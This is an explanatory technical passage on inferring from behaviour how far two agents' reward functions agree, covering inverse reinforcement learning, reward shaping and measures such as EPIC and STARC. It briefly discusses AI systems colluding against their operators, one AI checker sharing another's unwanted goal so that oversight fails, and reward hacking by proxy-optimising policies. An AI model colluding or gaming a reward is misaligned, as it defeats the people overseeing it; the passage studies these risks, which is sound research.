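# Inferring from behaviour whether two agents share goals: the limits set by unidentifiable rewards

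## What it means to infer two agents' goals from what they do

Inferring shared goals from behaviour means judging, from two agents' actions alone, how far they want the same things. An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program. The smallest useful case has two agents and three outcomes, A, B and C. Each agent may choose one outcome, and both choose A. An observer must then judge whether they want the same things.

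Two agents who both choose A over B and C may rank all three options the same way. But Agent 1 may like B almost as much as A and detest C, while Agent 2 likes C almost as much as A and detests B. Or one of them may not value A itself and may have chosen it only to trade for something else later. The choice of A is consistent with all of these possibilities, and seeing it repeated a thousand times would not rule any of them out.

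Albrecht and Stone (2018), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, survey programs that model the agents around them, such as vehicles that must anticipate other vehicles and security systems that reason about adversaries' goals. They argue that such modelling is a key requirement for effective collaboration when agents have no protocol for coordinating. Comparing two AI systems' goals can help predict whether they will compete for a resource once both can reach it, or work together, possibly in ways their operators would not welcome. The comparison also matters when an operator has one AI system check another's work, because the operator is relying on the two not to fail in the same way. If both pursue the same unwanted goal, the check is unlikely to catch the problem.

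In all these cases we want to know what the agents would do in new circumstances, so a list of past actions is not enough. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past sales are a poor guide to the effect of a lower one. Economists therefore estimated Danish consumers' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then used those preferences to compute what consumers would do under other taxes.

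### The parts of a decision problem

Most work on this subject describes an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard version with six parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the dynamics, a rule for where the agent starts, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action.

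A reward function is a rule that gives a number to each state, action or transition (a transition being one step from a state, by an action, to the next state). It stands for what the agent is after. Agent 1's might give 2 to A, 1 to B and 0 to C. The discount factor, written $\gamma$ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later: at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, as 9 after one step and as 8.1 after two. The agent tries to make the discounted sum of its rewards, called the return, as large as it can on average:

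$$G = R(s_0,a_0,s_1) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1,s_2) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2,s_3) + \dots$$

An observer sees the agent's policy, or samples from it. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. "Always take A" is a policy, and so is "take A nine times in ten and B otherwise". The example with A, B and C is about as small as an MDP gets. It has one starting state and three actions, each of which leads with certainty to its own outcome, and then the process stops.

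A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps reach a terminal goal. For someone who saves coins to buy bread, bread is a terminal goal and coins are an instrumental one. In an MDP that describes this person, the reward function would give reward for the bread and none for the coins. States with coins in hand would still have a high value, which is the expected return from that point on. An observer who sees only the saving cannot easily tell whether the person wants the coins for their own sake or for what they can buy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, call separating immediate rewards from future ones the fundamental challenge of the field.

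### Working backwards from actions

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the field that studies how to infer a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a given reward and finds good behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave IRL its usual formulation in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the environment is known and that the observed policy is optimal, meaning that no other policy earns a higher expected return. The problem is then to find the reward functions that would make the observed policy optimal.

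Their answer is a set of inequalities. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for rewards that attach to states. A policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $R$ lists the reward of each state, $P_\pi$ is the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, $P_a$ is the same table when it takes action $a$ everywhere, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ is the value of each state for an agent that keeps to its policy. The factor in front of it compares where the policy leads next with where $a$ would lead. The condition therefore means that the agent would not gain in any state by departing from its policy for one step.

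Many different rewards can satisfy these inequalities. If the agent chooses A, they require only that A's reward be at least B's and at least C's, which puts just two loose constraints on three unknown numbers. Some of the rewards that fit are absurd. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the condition, because an agent with that reward is indifferent between all actions. Cao and colleagues point to another empty fit, a reward function that rewards the agent only for the actions it took.

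Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They addressed it with a heuristic that picks, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. That may be good enough for a robot that has to copy a demonstration, but it is risky for comparing two agents, because the selection rule itself may make their inferred rewards resemble each other.

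### Why the same actions fit many rewards

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind, under the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Longer observation reduces sampling error, but it cannot distinguish between two reward functions that would produce exactly the same behaviour. The compatible set contains all the reward functions that would produce the observed behaviour under the stated assumptions. There are three basic reasons why this set does not shrink to a single reward function.

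The most harmless ambiguity is the choice of units. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number does not change which policy is best. Neither does adding a constant to every reward, provided the process never stops. If the agent can end the task early, adding a positive constant to the reward for each step gives it a reason to continue. Amin and Singh, whose setting is a process that never stops, compare the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) with (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1), obtained from the first list by subtracting 1 and dividing by 3. They regard the two lists as one reward written in two ways.

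Potential shaping is less obvious and does more damage. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives a number, its potential, to each state (with zero for states where the process ends), and change the reward to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent now gains the discounted potential of the state it enters and loses the potential of the state it leaves. Along a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions), most of these terms cancel. The first step contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$. The second, discounted once, contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, whose last term cancels the first term of the previous step. After $n$ steps only $\gamma^n\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the first term goes to zero as $n$ grows because of the discounting. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state. Every plan from that state gains or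 loses the same amount, so the best plan does not change.

Suppose an agent goes from a start through a halfway point M to A, with a reward of 0 for reaching M, 10 for reaching A and $\gamma = 0.9$. The return is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$. Potential-based shaping, with a potential of 5 at M and 0 elsewhere, changes the rewards to 4.5 for reaching M and 5 for reaching A, but the return is still $4.5 + 0.9 \times 5 = 9$. M is only a stepping stone under the original reward, while under the shaped reward the agent appears to value it nearly as much as A. No behaviour in this environment can distinguish the two rewards, so actions alone don't show which goals are terminal and which are instrumental.

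In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping always preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except positive scaling can change the optimal policy in some environment. In a single known environment, other changes to the reward usually leave behaviour unchanged too. For instance, Skalse and colleagues show that if an action can lead to several states, reward can be moved from one of them to another without affecting behaviour, as long as the average over them stays the same.

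The remaining reason is that the agents never face some choices. Both agents took A, and neither had to choose between B and C. Amin and Singh illustrate this with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also like another square, y, somewhat less and pass through it whenever that adds no steps. Its paths are the same either way, and only a maze with different walls could reveal which is true. The resulting error can be large. In Amin and Singh's simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the best square was worth 10, five others were worth 1 and the rest nothing, the best estimate from any single maze was still wrong by more than 5 on at least one square. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the point to very general state and action spaces, proving that, for one environment and one starting distribution,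 behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and arbitrary changes on whatever the agent has zero probability of visiting.

Amin and Singh distinguish two reasons why behaviour may not identify an agent's reward. One is that the reward's units are a choice of representation, which no experiment can settle and no one needs to settle. The other is that some options haven't been tested, and observing the agent in new environments can narrow that gap in the evidence.

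### An agent that chooses with noise

A strictly optimal agent is a poor informant. It shows which option is best and nothing about the rest, and a tiny advantage produces the same action as a huge one. Much of the literature, and the calculations further on, use a noisy chooser instead, the Boltzmann-rational agent, whose probability of taking an action rises exponentially with the action's value:

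$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\exp(\beta\,Q(s,a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\,Q(s,a'))}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. The number $\beta$ sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in value. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C and $\beta = 1$, the agent takes A about 67 per cent of the time, B 24 per cent and C 9 per cent. At $\beta = 5$ it takes A in more than 99 per cent of cases, and at $\beta = 0$ it picks at random. (Authors differ on whether "acting well afterwards" should allow for the agent's own future noise. In a single choice, like this one, the versions coincide.)

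The logarithm of the ratio between two actions' frequencies equals $\beta$ times the difference in their values, so the agent's mistakes, its rare choices of B and C, reveal how it ranks those actions and by how much. But behaviour can't separate the scale of the reward from $\beta$, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves the behaviour unchanged.

How much does this leave open? For an agent of this kind, with the noise level, the dynamics and the discount factor all known, Cao and colleagues write down every compatible reward:

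$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s')],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the next state $s'$, and $v$ may be any function of the state whatever. They give a simple count to go with it. With $n$ states and $k$ actions a reward has $nk$ unknown numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$, because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. So $n$ numbers stay free, one for each state. In the single choice among A, B and C that is one free number, the constant. In longer problems the free part is exactly potential shaping. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same family of rewards and then singles out one member as its canonical form, an agreed representative of the class.

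The noise in an agent's behaviour can be explained in more than one way. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that an agent with private, momentary shifts in taste and an agent that places some value on varying its actions can produce identical data. Real agents may fit neither description, and irrational agents raise other difficulties.

### From one agent to two

Recovering one agent's goals means finding its reward function, or as much of it as the data allow. Comparing two agents' goals requires knowing only how far their reward functions agree, which can be known without knowing either function. According to Skalse and colleagues, ambiguity about a reward does no harm to a given use if every reward compatible with the data leads to the same answer. They apply this principle to one reward at a time. Applying it to two agents means comparing every reward compatible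 with Agent 1's behaviour with every reward compatible with Agent 2's, and checking whether the level of agreement is always the same.

Comparing two agents' goals is sometimes harder than inferring the goals of either one. Suppose Agent 1 may prefer B to C or C to B, and so may Agent 2. There are then four possible combinations of preferences. The agents agree about B and C in two of them and disagree in the other two, so modest uncertainty about each agent's goals can lead to serious uncertainty about how those goals relate.

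Comparing two agents' rewards is sometimes easier than identifying either one. An observer can tell whether Agent 1's rewards rise and fall with Agent 2's without knowing whether they are in dollars or cents, because a correlation ignores both the constant and the positive scale. Shaping can also be irrelevant to the comparison. Kang restates a theorem from econometrics that applies to two noisy agents of the kind just described, with the same dynamics, discount factor and noise level. Their policies are identical if and only if their rewards differ by potential shaping alone. An observer who sees identical policies therefore knows that the two rewards belong to the same class, even though neither is identifiable. When the policies differ, subtracting one agent's version of the formula above from the other's leaves one unknown function of the state instead of two.

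Without the noise, identical policies no longer imply equivalent rewards, as the two agents who both took A show. The result also fails if one agent discounts the future more steeply, acts under different dynamics, or has a different $\beta$ that the observer does not know.

To compare two agents' goals, we therefore need to choose a measure of agreement, find the range of correlations that the observed actions allow, and state how each agent turns its goals into actions. We then consider two rival explanations, that unrelated goals happen to produce similar actions and that the agents cooperate for strategic reasons. Finally, we discuss which observations would narrow the answer and work through an example, the claim that language models share values.

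## Choosing a measure of goal correlation

Goal correlation measures how far two agents' reward functions agree, on a scale from -1 to 1. The obvious way to compute it is to take the Pearson correlation between the agents' rewards for the same transitions. The correlation is 1 when the two sets of rewards rise and fall in exact proportion, -1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises, and 0 when they have no linear relation. This works for a single choice among outcomes A, B and C. If Agent 1 values them at 10, 9 and 0, and Agent 2 values them at 10, 0 and 9, both choose A, but their goal correlation is -0.34. In problems with more than one step, however, the raw correlation may depend only on how someone wrote the rewards down.

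### How the raw correlation goes wrong

In a simple example, an agent moves between two states, x and y, with a discount factor of 0.5. It can make four transitions, xx, xy, yx and yy (the first letter is the starting state), which we weight equally. Reward 1 is 1 for any transition that ends in y and 0 otherwise, so its values in that order are (0, 1, 0, 1). Reward 2 is 2 for any transition that starts in y and 0 otherwise, so its values are (0, 0, 2, 2).

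An agent deciding where to go next has no reason to choose differently under the two rewards. Arriving in y earns 1 at once under Reward 1. Under Reward 2 it earns 2 one step later, which is worth 1 now. The two rewards differ by potential shaping (see the previous section), with a potential of 0 at x and -2 at y. But their raw correlation is 0, because subtracting each list's average leaves (-0.5, 0.5, -0.5, 0.5) and (-1, -1, 1, 1), and the products of matching entries sum to 0. An observer who relied on this figure would conclude that two agents with the same goal have unrelated goals.

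Raw correlation can also make opposite goals look alike. For example, one agent might have Reward 1 and seek y, while the other has its exact negative and avoids y. Shaping both rewards with a potential of -20 at y turns the lists into (0, -9, 20, 11) and (0, -11, 20, 9). Their raw correlation is 0.997, although the agents still want opposite things.

Measuring the distance between the two lists instead of their correlation doesn't help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that two rewards can be far apart in ordinary (L2) distance and still rank all policies alike, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. For example, multiplying a reward by 0.001 and by -0.001 gives two almost identical lists of numbers with opposite rankings of policies.

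### EPIC: correlating canonical forms

The remedy is to strip out the shaping before comparing. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, do this with a measure they call EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. It first replaces each reward by a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

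Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from a chosen distribution, and $A$ is an action drawn from another. The formula adds the discounted average reward for steps out of the state just reached, subtracts the average reward for steps out of the state just left, and subtracts a constant. Shaping changes those averages by enough to cancel its effect on the step itself. The calculation for x and y, with both states equally likely, is as follows.

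| | xx | xy | yx | yy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| plus 0.5 × average out of the arrival state | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| minus average out of the departure state | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| minus 0.5 × overall average | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 | -0.25 |
| **Canonical form of Reward 1** | **-0.5** | **0.5** | **-0.5** | **0.5** |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| plus 0.5 × average out of the arrival state | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
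| minus average out of the departure state | 0 | 0 | -2 | -2 |
| minus 0.5 × overall average | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 | -0.5 |
| **Canonical form of Reward 2** | **-0.5** | **0.5** | **-0.5** | **0.5** |

The canonical forms are identical and their correlation is 1. EPIC then turns the correlation $\rho$ into a distance,

$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2},$$

which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposed ones. To get back to a goal correlation, compute $\rho = 1 - 2D^2$. The correlation needs a weighting of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. In the single choice among A, B and C there is no shaping to remove, so EPIC reduces to the plain correlation of three numbers.

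A small EPIC distance carries a guarantee. Suppose Agent 1 hands control to Agent 2, who then does what is best by its own reward. Agent 1's regret is the return it loses compared with acting for itself. Gleave and colleagues prove that this regret is at most

$$16\,K\,\lVert R_1\rVert_2\,(1-\gamma)^{-1} D,$$

where $\lVert R_1\rVert_2$ is the overall size of Agent 1's rewards and $K$ grows when the coverage distribution gives little weight to transitions that either agent's best policy makes. So the loss vanishes as the distance goes to zero, whatever the dynamics. The bound is loose, however. At a discount factor of 0.99 the constants alone multiply the distance by 1,600, before $K$ comes in.

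One of their examples shows how agents with different rewards can behave the same way. It defines two rewards, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move goes where the agent intends, the same route is best for both, so watching the agents would show no difference. If the agents sometimes slip, the Cliff agent takes a detour that lowers its reward by 1 to stay away from a drop that would lower it by 4. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, a correlation of about 0.85. EPIC can detect the difference because it is computed directly from the reward tables.

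In a task where a point moves along a line, EPIC gave equivalent rewards a distance below 0.001. Gleave and colleagues also tried correlating the returns of whole episodes. This gave one equivalent pair a distance of 0.56, because shaping shifts the returns when the starting position varies, as it did here. A third method, which searches for the closest pair of equivalent rewards, gave 0.58 and took 31 hours to run its comparisons. EPIC took under two hours, or 17 seconds at lower precision.

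Their maze experiment is more informative for anyone who wants to infer goals from behaviour. They trained several reward models, two of them by a form of IRL that learns a policy alongside the reward. The two learned policies scored -5.43 and -5.05 on the true reward, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward (-5.19). But the inferred rewards were at EPIC distances of 0.57 and 0.78 from the true reward when transitions were weighted by random movement, which correspond to correlations of about 0.35 and -0.20. New policies trained from scratch on these rewards scored only -27 and -31. One method therefore learned a good policy alongside a reward that was slightly negatively correlated with the true reward over the wider range of transitions.

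*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) points out that calculating the canonical form exactly requires the reward of every transition. This is feasible only in small problems, so in larger ones people estimate the canonical form from samples.

### Bringing in the dynamics: DARD and STARC

EPIC's averages pair every state with every other state, including pairs that no action connects. This is deliberate, because it makes the comparison hold under any dynamics, but it causes problems when the rewards are learned from data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A reward model trained on real movements has no data on such a step, so its output may be close to arbitrary.

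Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) keeps the structure of EPIC but takes the averages over places the agent could actually get to:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Now $S'$ is the state that action $A$ leads to from $s$, and $S''$ is the state it leads to from $s'$. Computing this requires a model of the dynamics, which can be learned.

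Wulfe and colleagues compared EPIC and DARD on a reward that equals a shaped version of the true one on possible transitions and is random noise on impossible ones. In a task where the agent steers between bouncing balls, EPIC gave a distance of 0.64 from the true reward and DARD gave 0. In a robot-arm task, they compared two learned rewards, one trained on numerical labels and one on preferences between trajectories. Policies trained on the first earned 82, and those trained on the second earned 33. EPIC, weighted by random movement, wrongly placed the second closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD placed the first closer (0.050 against 0.064). However, DARD mostly picks up noise where neighbouring transitions all have nearly the same reward, as with a robot that moves in tiny steps.

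Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a whole family of measures by three steps. The first is a linear map to a canonical form that removes potential shaping and also the other ambiguity described earlier, in which reward moves between an action's possible results without changing the average. The next step divides by the size of what is left, so that units drop out, and the last measures a distance. Their main example of a canonical form uses the value $V^\pi$ of each state under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as acting at random:

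$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big].$$

The average covers only the states the action can lead to, so impossible transitions have no effect. DARD does not fully exclude them. Skalse and colleagues construct an environment with three states that follow a fixed cycle whatever the agent does, and two rewards that differ only on impossible transitions. All policies are equally good under each reward, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is above zero.

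A STARC distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. STARC measures are also provably *sound* and *complete*. Soundness means that if Agent 2's reward favours a change of policy, Agent 1's loss from that change, as a share of everything Agent 1 could gain or lose, is at most a constant times the distance. Completeness means that when the distance is large, some change of policy leaves Agent 2 no worse off but loses Agent 1 a correspondingly large share. Any two measures with both properties agree up to constant factors. EPIC is not sound in this sense, because its bound scales with the size of the reward numbers, which can be huge even where the agent can affect very little. Gleave and colleagues observed that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because if the world moves at random regardless of what anyone does, no policy is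 worse than any other. STARC avoids this problem by fixing the environment.

Skalse and colleagues generated random decision problems with 32 states and 4 actions, drew 49,152 pairs of rewards, and checked how closely 223 measures correlated with regret. The correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD, and 0.856 for the STARC measure described above. It rose to 0.873 when they replaced STARC's root of summed squares with a sum of absolute values. STARC's advantage is modest. A poor choice of norms had a much larger effect, lowering the correlation for the EPIC-based measure to 0.052.

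A second experiment estimated distances from samples in a continuous robot-arm task, on a scale where 0 means equivalent and 2 means opposite. A shaped copy of the true reward, which is equivalent to it, came out at 0.90, a random reward at 1.38 and the negated reward at 1.71. The order is correct, which was enough for ranking reward models. But if these distances were converted to correlations, the equivalent reward would score about 0.6 instead of 1, and the opposite one about -0.45 instead of -1. Anyone who reports a goal correlation from sampled data should first test the estimator on pairs whose true correlation they know.

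The choice between EPIC and STARC depends on what the comparison is for. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal chance. One agent gets 2 for heads and nothing for tails, and the other gets the reverse. Both expect 1, so no behaviour in this environment can distinguish them, and the STARC distance between their rewards is zero. The EPIC distance is not. The difference EPIC measures can matter if the coin is later replaced with a biased one, because the agents would then expect different rewards. But an observer who has only watched agents with the fair coin cannot learn the rewards needed to compute the EPIC distance.

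All these measures take reward functions as input. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey, recommends them for comparing a learned reward with a known true reward. This is easier than comparing two agents' goals from their actions alone.

### Alignment between players in a game

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, measure agreement among players who affect each other. In a delegation game, each of several people (the principals) hands a task to a machine agent, and the agents then interact. In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 and a beach road worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3 and gets 3. If both take the beach road, each loses 2 and gets 0. If they take different roads, the car on the motorway gets 6 and the other gets 2.

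Their *individual alignment* compares one agent with its principal, though the formula serves for any two parties. It takes each one's payoffs over all outcomes, subtracts a central value, divides by the size of what remains, and measures the gap:

$$IA = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\, m(\hat u_\nu - u_\nu),$$

where $\hat u_\nu$ and $u_\nu$ are the adjusted payoffs of principal and agent and $m$ is the measure of size. In their experiments the central value is the average and the size is ordinary Euclidean length. In that case the formula works out as $1 - \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, which is one minus the distance that EPIC uses. The scale needs care, since an alignment of 0.29 means no correlation whatever.

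*Collective alignment* asks how far each player's payoffs are from those of an imaginary player who cares only about the group's total welfare. It averages these gaps, giving more weight to players with stronger preferences:

$$CA = 1 - \sum_i \frac{m^i}{\sum_j m^j}\; m(\mu^w - u^i_\nu).$$

Here $m^i$ is the strength of player $i$'s preferences and $\mu^w$ is the adjusted welfare of the group. For the two cars, the payoffs over the four outcomes have a correlation of about 0.15, and their collective alignment is 0.35. Multiplying the first car's payoffs by 100 changes neither its choices nor the correlation, but it raises collective alignment to 0.97, because the group's welfare is now almost entirely the first car's. The measure is meant to respond this way, but behaviour doesn't reveal the units of an agent's reward, so an observer can't compute collective alignment from behaviour without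 assuming how one agent's units compare with the other's.

Sourbut and colleagues also tested whether one can infer the measures from limited data, using 100 randomly generated games at each of several sizes, from ten outcomes to ten thousand. They found alignment much easier to estimate than capabilities, meaning how well the agents pursue their goals, alone and together. But their data included the payoffs that every player received as well as what the players did, so estimating alignment meant computing the formula on a sample of outcomes. An observer who sees only actions has to infer the payoffs first, and many rewards fit the same actions. By the paper's definitions, any degree of alignment can go with any degree of capability, so two agents who end up with a poor joint result may have conflicting goals or may just be bad at coordinating.

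### Goals that refer to their holder

The two cars use the same description of what is good: a fast road, preferably empty. Each takes the motorway when tested alone, and their rewards in these solo tests have a correlation of 1, but over the outcomes they share, the correlation is 0.15.

This happens because the goal is agent-relative, meaning that it refers to whoever holds it. A starker case is two copies of one program, each of which wants a resource for itself. Alone in a room with the resource, each copy gets 1 for "I have it" and 0 for "I don't", so the two reward functions are the same. If both copies are in one room, either Copy 1 or Copy 2 gets the resource. Copy 1's rewards for these two outcomes are (1, 0) and Copy 2's are (0, 1), which gives a correlation of -1. If we add a third outcome in which neither copy gets the resource, the correlation is -0.5, because both copies give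 this outcome a reward of 0.

A test of one agent alone can't distinguish a goal such as "the resource is in use" from "I am using the resource", even though two agents with the first goal will help each other and two with the second may fight. Before computing a correlation, an analyst should rewrite both rewards over one list of outcomes that names the parties, replacing "I have it" with "Copy 1 has it". The correlation from solitary tests still helps predict whether one copy will behave like the other in the same position, but forecasting conflict or collusion requires the correlation over shared outcomes.

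### Sizes or ranks, one pair or many

Pearson correlation is a cardinal measure: it takes account of how much better one outcome is than another. An ordinal measure uses only the order of the outcomes. Kendall's tau, for example, is the number of pairs of outcomes that the agents rank the same way, minus the number they rank differently, divided by the total number of pairs. The two kinds of measure can differ even in sign. If one agent values outcomes A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the other values them at 10, 0 and 9, both prefer A to B and A to C, but they rank B and C differently. Tau is therefore +0.33, while the Pearson correlation is -0.34.

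The sizes matter as soon as agents face risk or have to compromise. Consider two agents who both rank A over B over C, one with values (10, 9, 0) and the other with (10, 1, 0). Their tau is 1 and their correlation only 0.65. Offered B for certain or an even chance of A or C, the first takes B and the second gambles. Sourbut and colleagues build their measures on preferences over such gambles for this reason. An ordinal measure is more modest, and it is the honest choice when the data contain only rankings. (Some comparisons of language models use cosine similarity between estimated utilities, which is the Pearson correlation if one first subtracts the averages.)

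Goal correlation is also ambiguous because it can be calculated across outcomes or across pairs of agents. For one fixed pair, it is calculated across outcomes and measures whether Agent 1's reward tends to be high where Agent 2's is. For a population of pairs, it can be calculated across the pairs, to measure whether a high reward for outcome A in the first agent tends to go with a high reward for A in the second. The simulations discussed later, which set the reward correlation of two agents on a small grid and observe the results, use the population version.

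People often overlook that independently drawn goals can still be strongly correlated. Statistical independence is a property of a distribution over pairs of reward functions, so a single fixed pair is neither independent nor dependent. If each agent's values for outcomes A, B and C are drawn separately from the same normal distribution, the agents' goals are independent by construction. Skalse and colleagues describe how utilities over a set of choices become points on a sphere once additive constants and units are removed. With three outcomes, the sphere is a circle, each agent's goal is a direction, and the correlation is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. Independent draws make every angle equally likely, so two thirds of these pairs have a correlation above 0.5 or below -0.5, and more than a quarter have one above 0.9 or below -0.9. With 101 outcomes, the typical size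 of a chance correlation falls to about 0.1.

The reverse inference also fails. If a coin toss decides whether the agents in each pair want exactly the same thing or exactly the opposite, the population correlation is zero, but no pair has unrelated goals. Claiming that two systems have independent goals requires evidence about the process that gave them their goals, or about many such pairs, and a near-zero correlation between two particular systems is not enough.

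### Which outcomes count

A correlation is an average, so it depends on the weight each outcome gets. For the same two agents, with (10, 9, 0) and (10, 0, 9), the correlation can be anywhere from −1 to 1, depending on the weights.

| Outcomes given equal weight | Goal correlation |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | -0.34 |
| A and B only | 1 |
| B and C only | -1 |

Sourbut and colleagues considered counting only outcomes that self-interested players might actually reach. They decided against it because the result of a game does not change how far the players' preferences agree, and in general they give every outcome some weight. But when the weight is spread widely, a high average agreement can hide a clash over the outcomes the agents like best, which are the ones they steer towards. This is the most serious objection to using any correlation as a measure of shared goals.

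Suppose there are 101 outcomes, which Agent 1 values from 0 to 100 in steps of 1. Agent 2 assigns the same values, except that it gives Agent 1's favourite outcome a 0. With all outcomes weighted equally, the correlation is 0.94. If Agent 1's favourite outcome occurs, Agent 2 gets one of its two worst outcomes. If Agent 2's favourite occurs, Agent 1 still receives 99 out of 100. Each agent's regret at the other's favourite outcome shows that only Agent 2 has reason to worry, which the correlation can't show because it is the same in both directions.

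Gleave and colleagues deliberately built a reward with this flaw. Their Mirage reward matches the true one in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Weighted by random movement, its EPIC distance from the true reward is 0.017, a correlation above 0.999. Yet a policy trained on it scored -30, while one trained on the true reward scored -5, so the correlation was useless for predicting the policy's performance. When they weighted transitions by a mixture of random and expert movement, which reaches the far side of the wall more often, the distance rose to 0.40 and the correlation fell to about 0.69. These results are consistent with their theorem, because the constant $K$ becomes enormous when the coverage distribution gives almost no weight to the place where an optimal agent ends up.

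One reply is to state whose behaviour supplies the weights. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reward correlated if it rises and falls with the true reward over the states and actions that a particular *base policy* visits. In its traffic simulation, the base policy is a model of ordinary human driving, the true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under ordinary driving. But a policy trained only on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast and left everyone on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Its true reward was -57 thousand, against -2.3 thousand for the base policy. In all five environments the paper examined, including one that tuned a language model on a learned model of human preferences, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it lowered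 the true reward.

Their theorem says how far such a correlation can stretch. Write $r$ for the correlation under the base policy, and measure both gains in standard deviations. Then for any new policy that does nothing the base policy never does,

$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

$\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions departs from the old one, giving much more weight to changes in those that were rare under the old policy. Let $r$ be 0.9 and the proxy gain 1. If $\chi^2$ is 1, the true gain is at least 0.63. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the lower bound is -0.34, so the correlation no longer guarantees any improvement. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised this kind of departure during training in the traffic task, the same proxy produced a true score of -1.15, better than the base policy's.

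The result applies to two agents if we treat Agent 2's reward as a proxy for Agent 1's. It supports a claim that the agents agree over what they do now and will keep agreeing while they act in much the same way. That may be enough for an operator whose systems do routine work under fixed conditions. It is little help in predicting what happens once the agents gain new options, because the theorem doesn't cover states or actions that the base policy never reaches. For such predictions, the weights must also cover the outcomes each agent would pursue if it could. An analyst who doesn't know those outcomes should report the correlation under several weightings.

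## Working out which correlations the observed actions allow

Even with a measure and a weighting fixed, the observed actions usually allow a range of goal correlations. To find that range, we first write down each agent's compatible set under a stated decision model, which is an assumption about how the agent turns its goals into actions. We then look for the pair of rewards, one from each set, with the lowest correlation, and for the pair with the highest:

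$$\rho_{\min} = \inf_{R_1 \in C_1,\; R_2 \in C_2} \rho(R_1,R_2), \qquad \rho_{\max} = \sup_{R_1 \in C_1,\; R_2 \in C_2} \rho(R_1,R_2).$$

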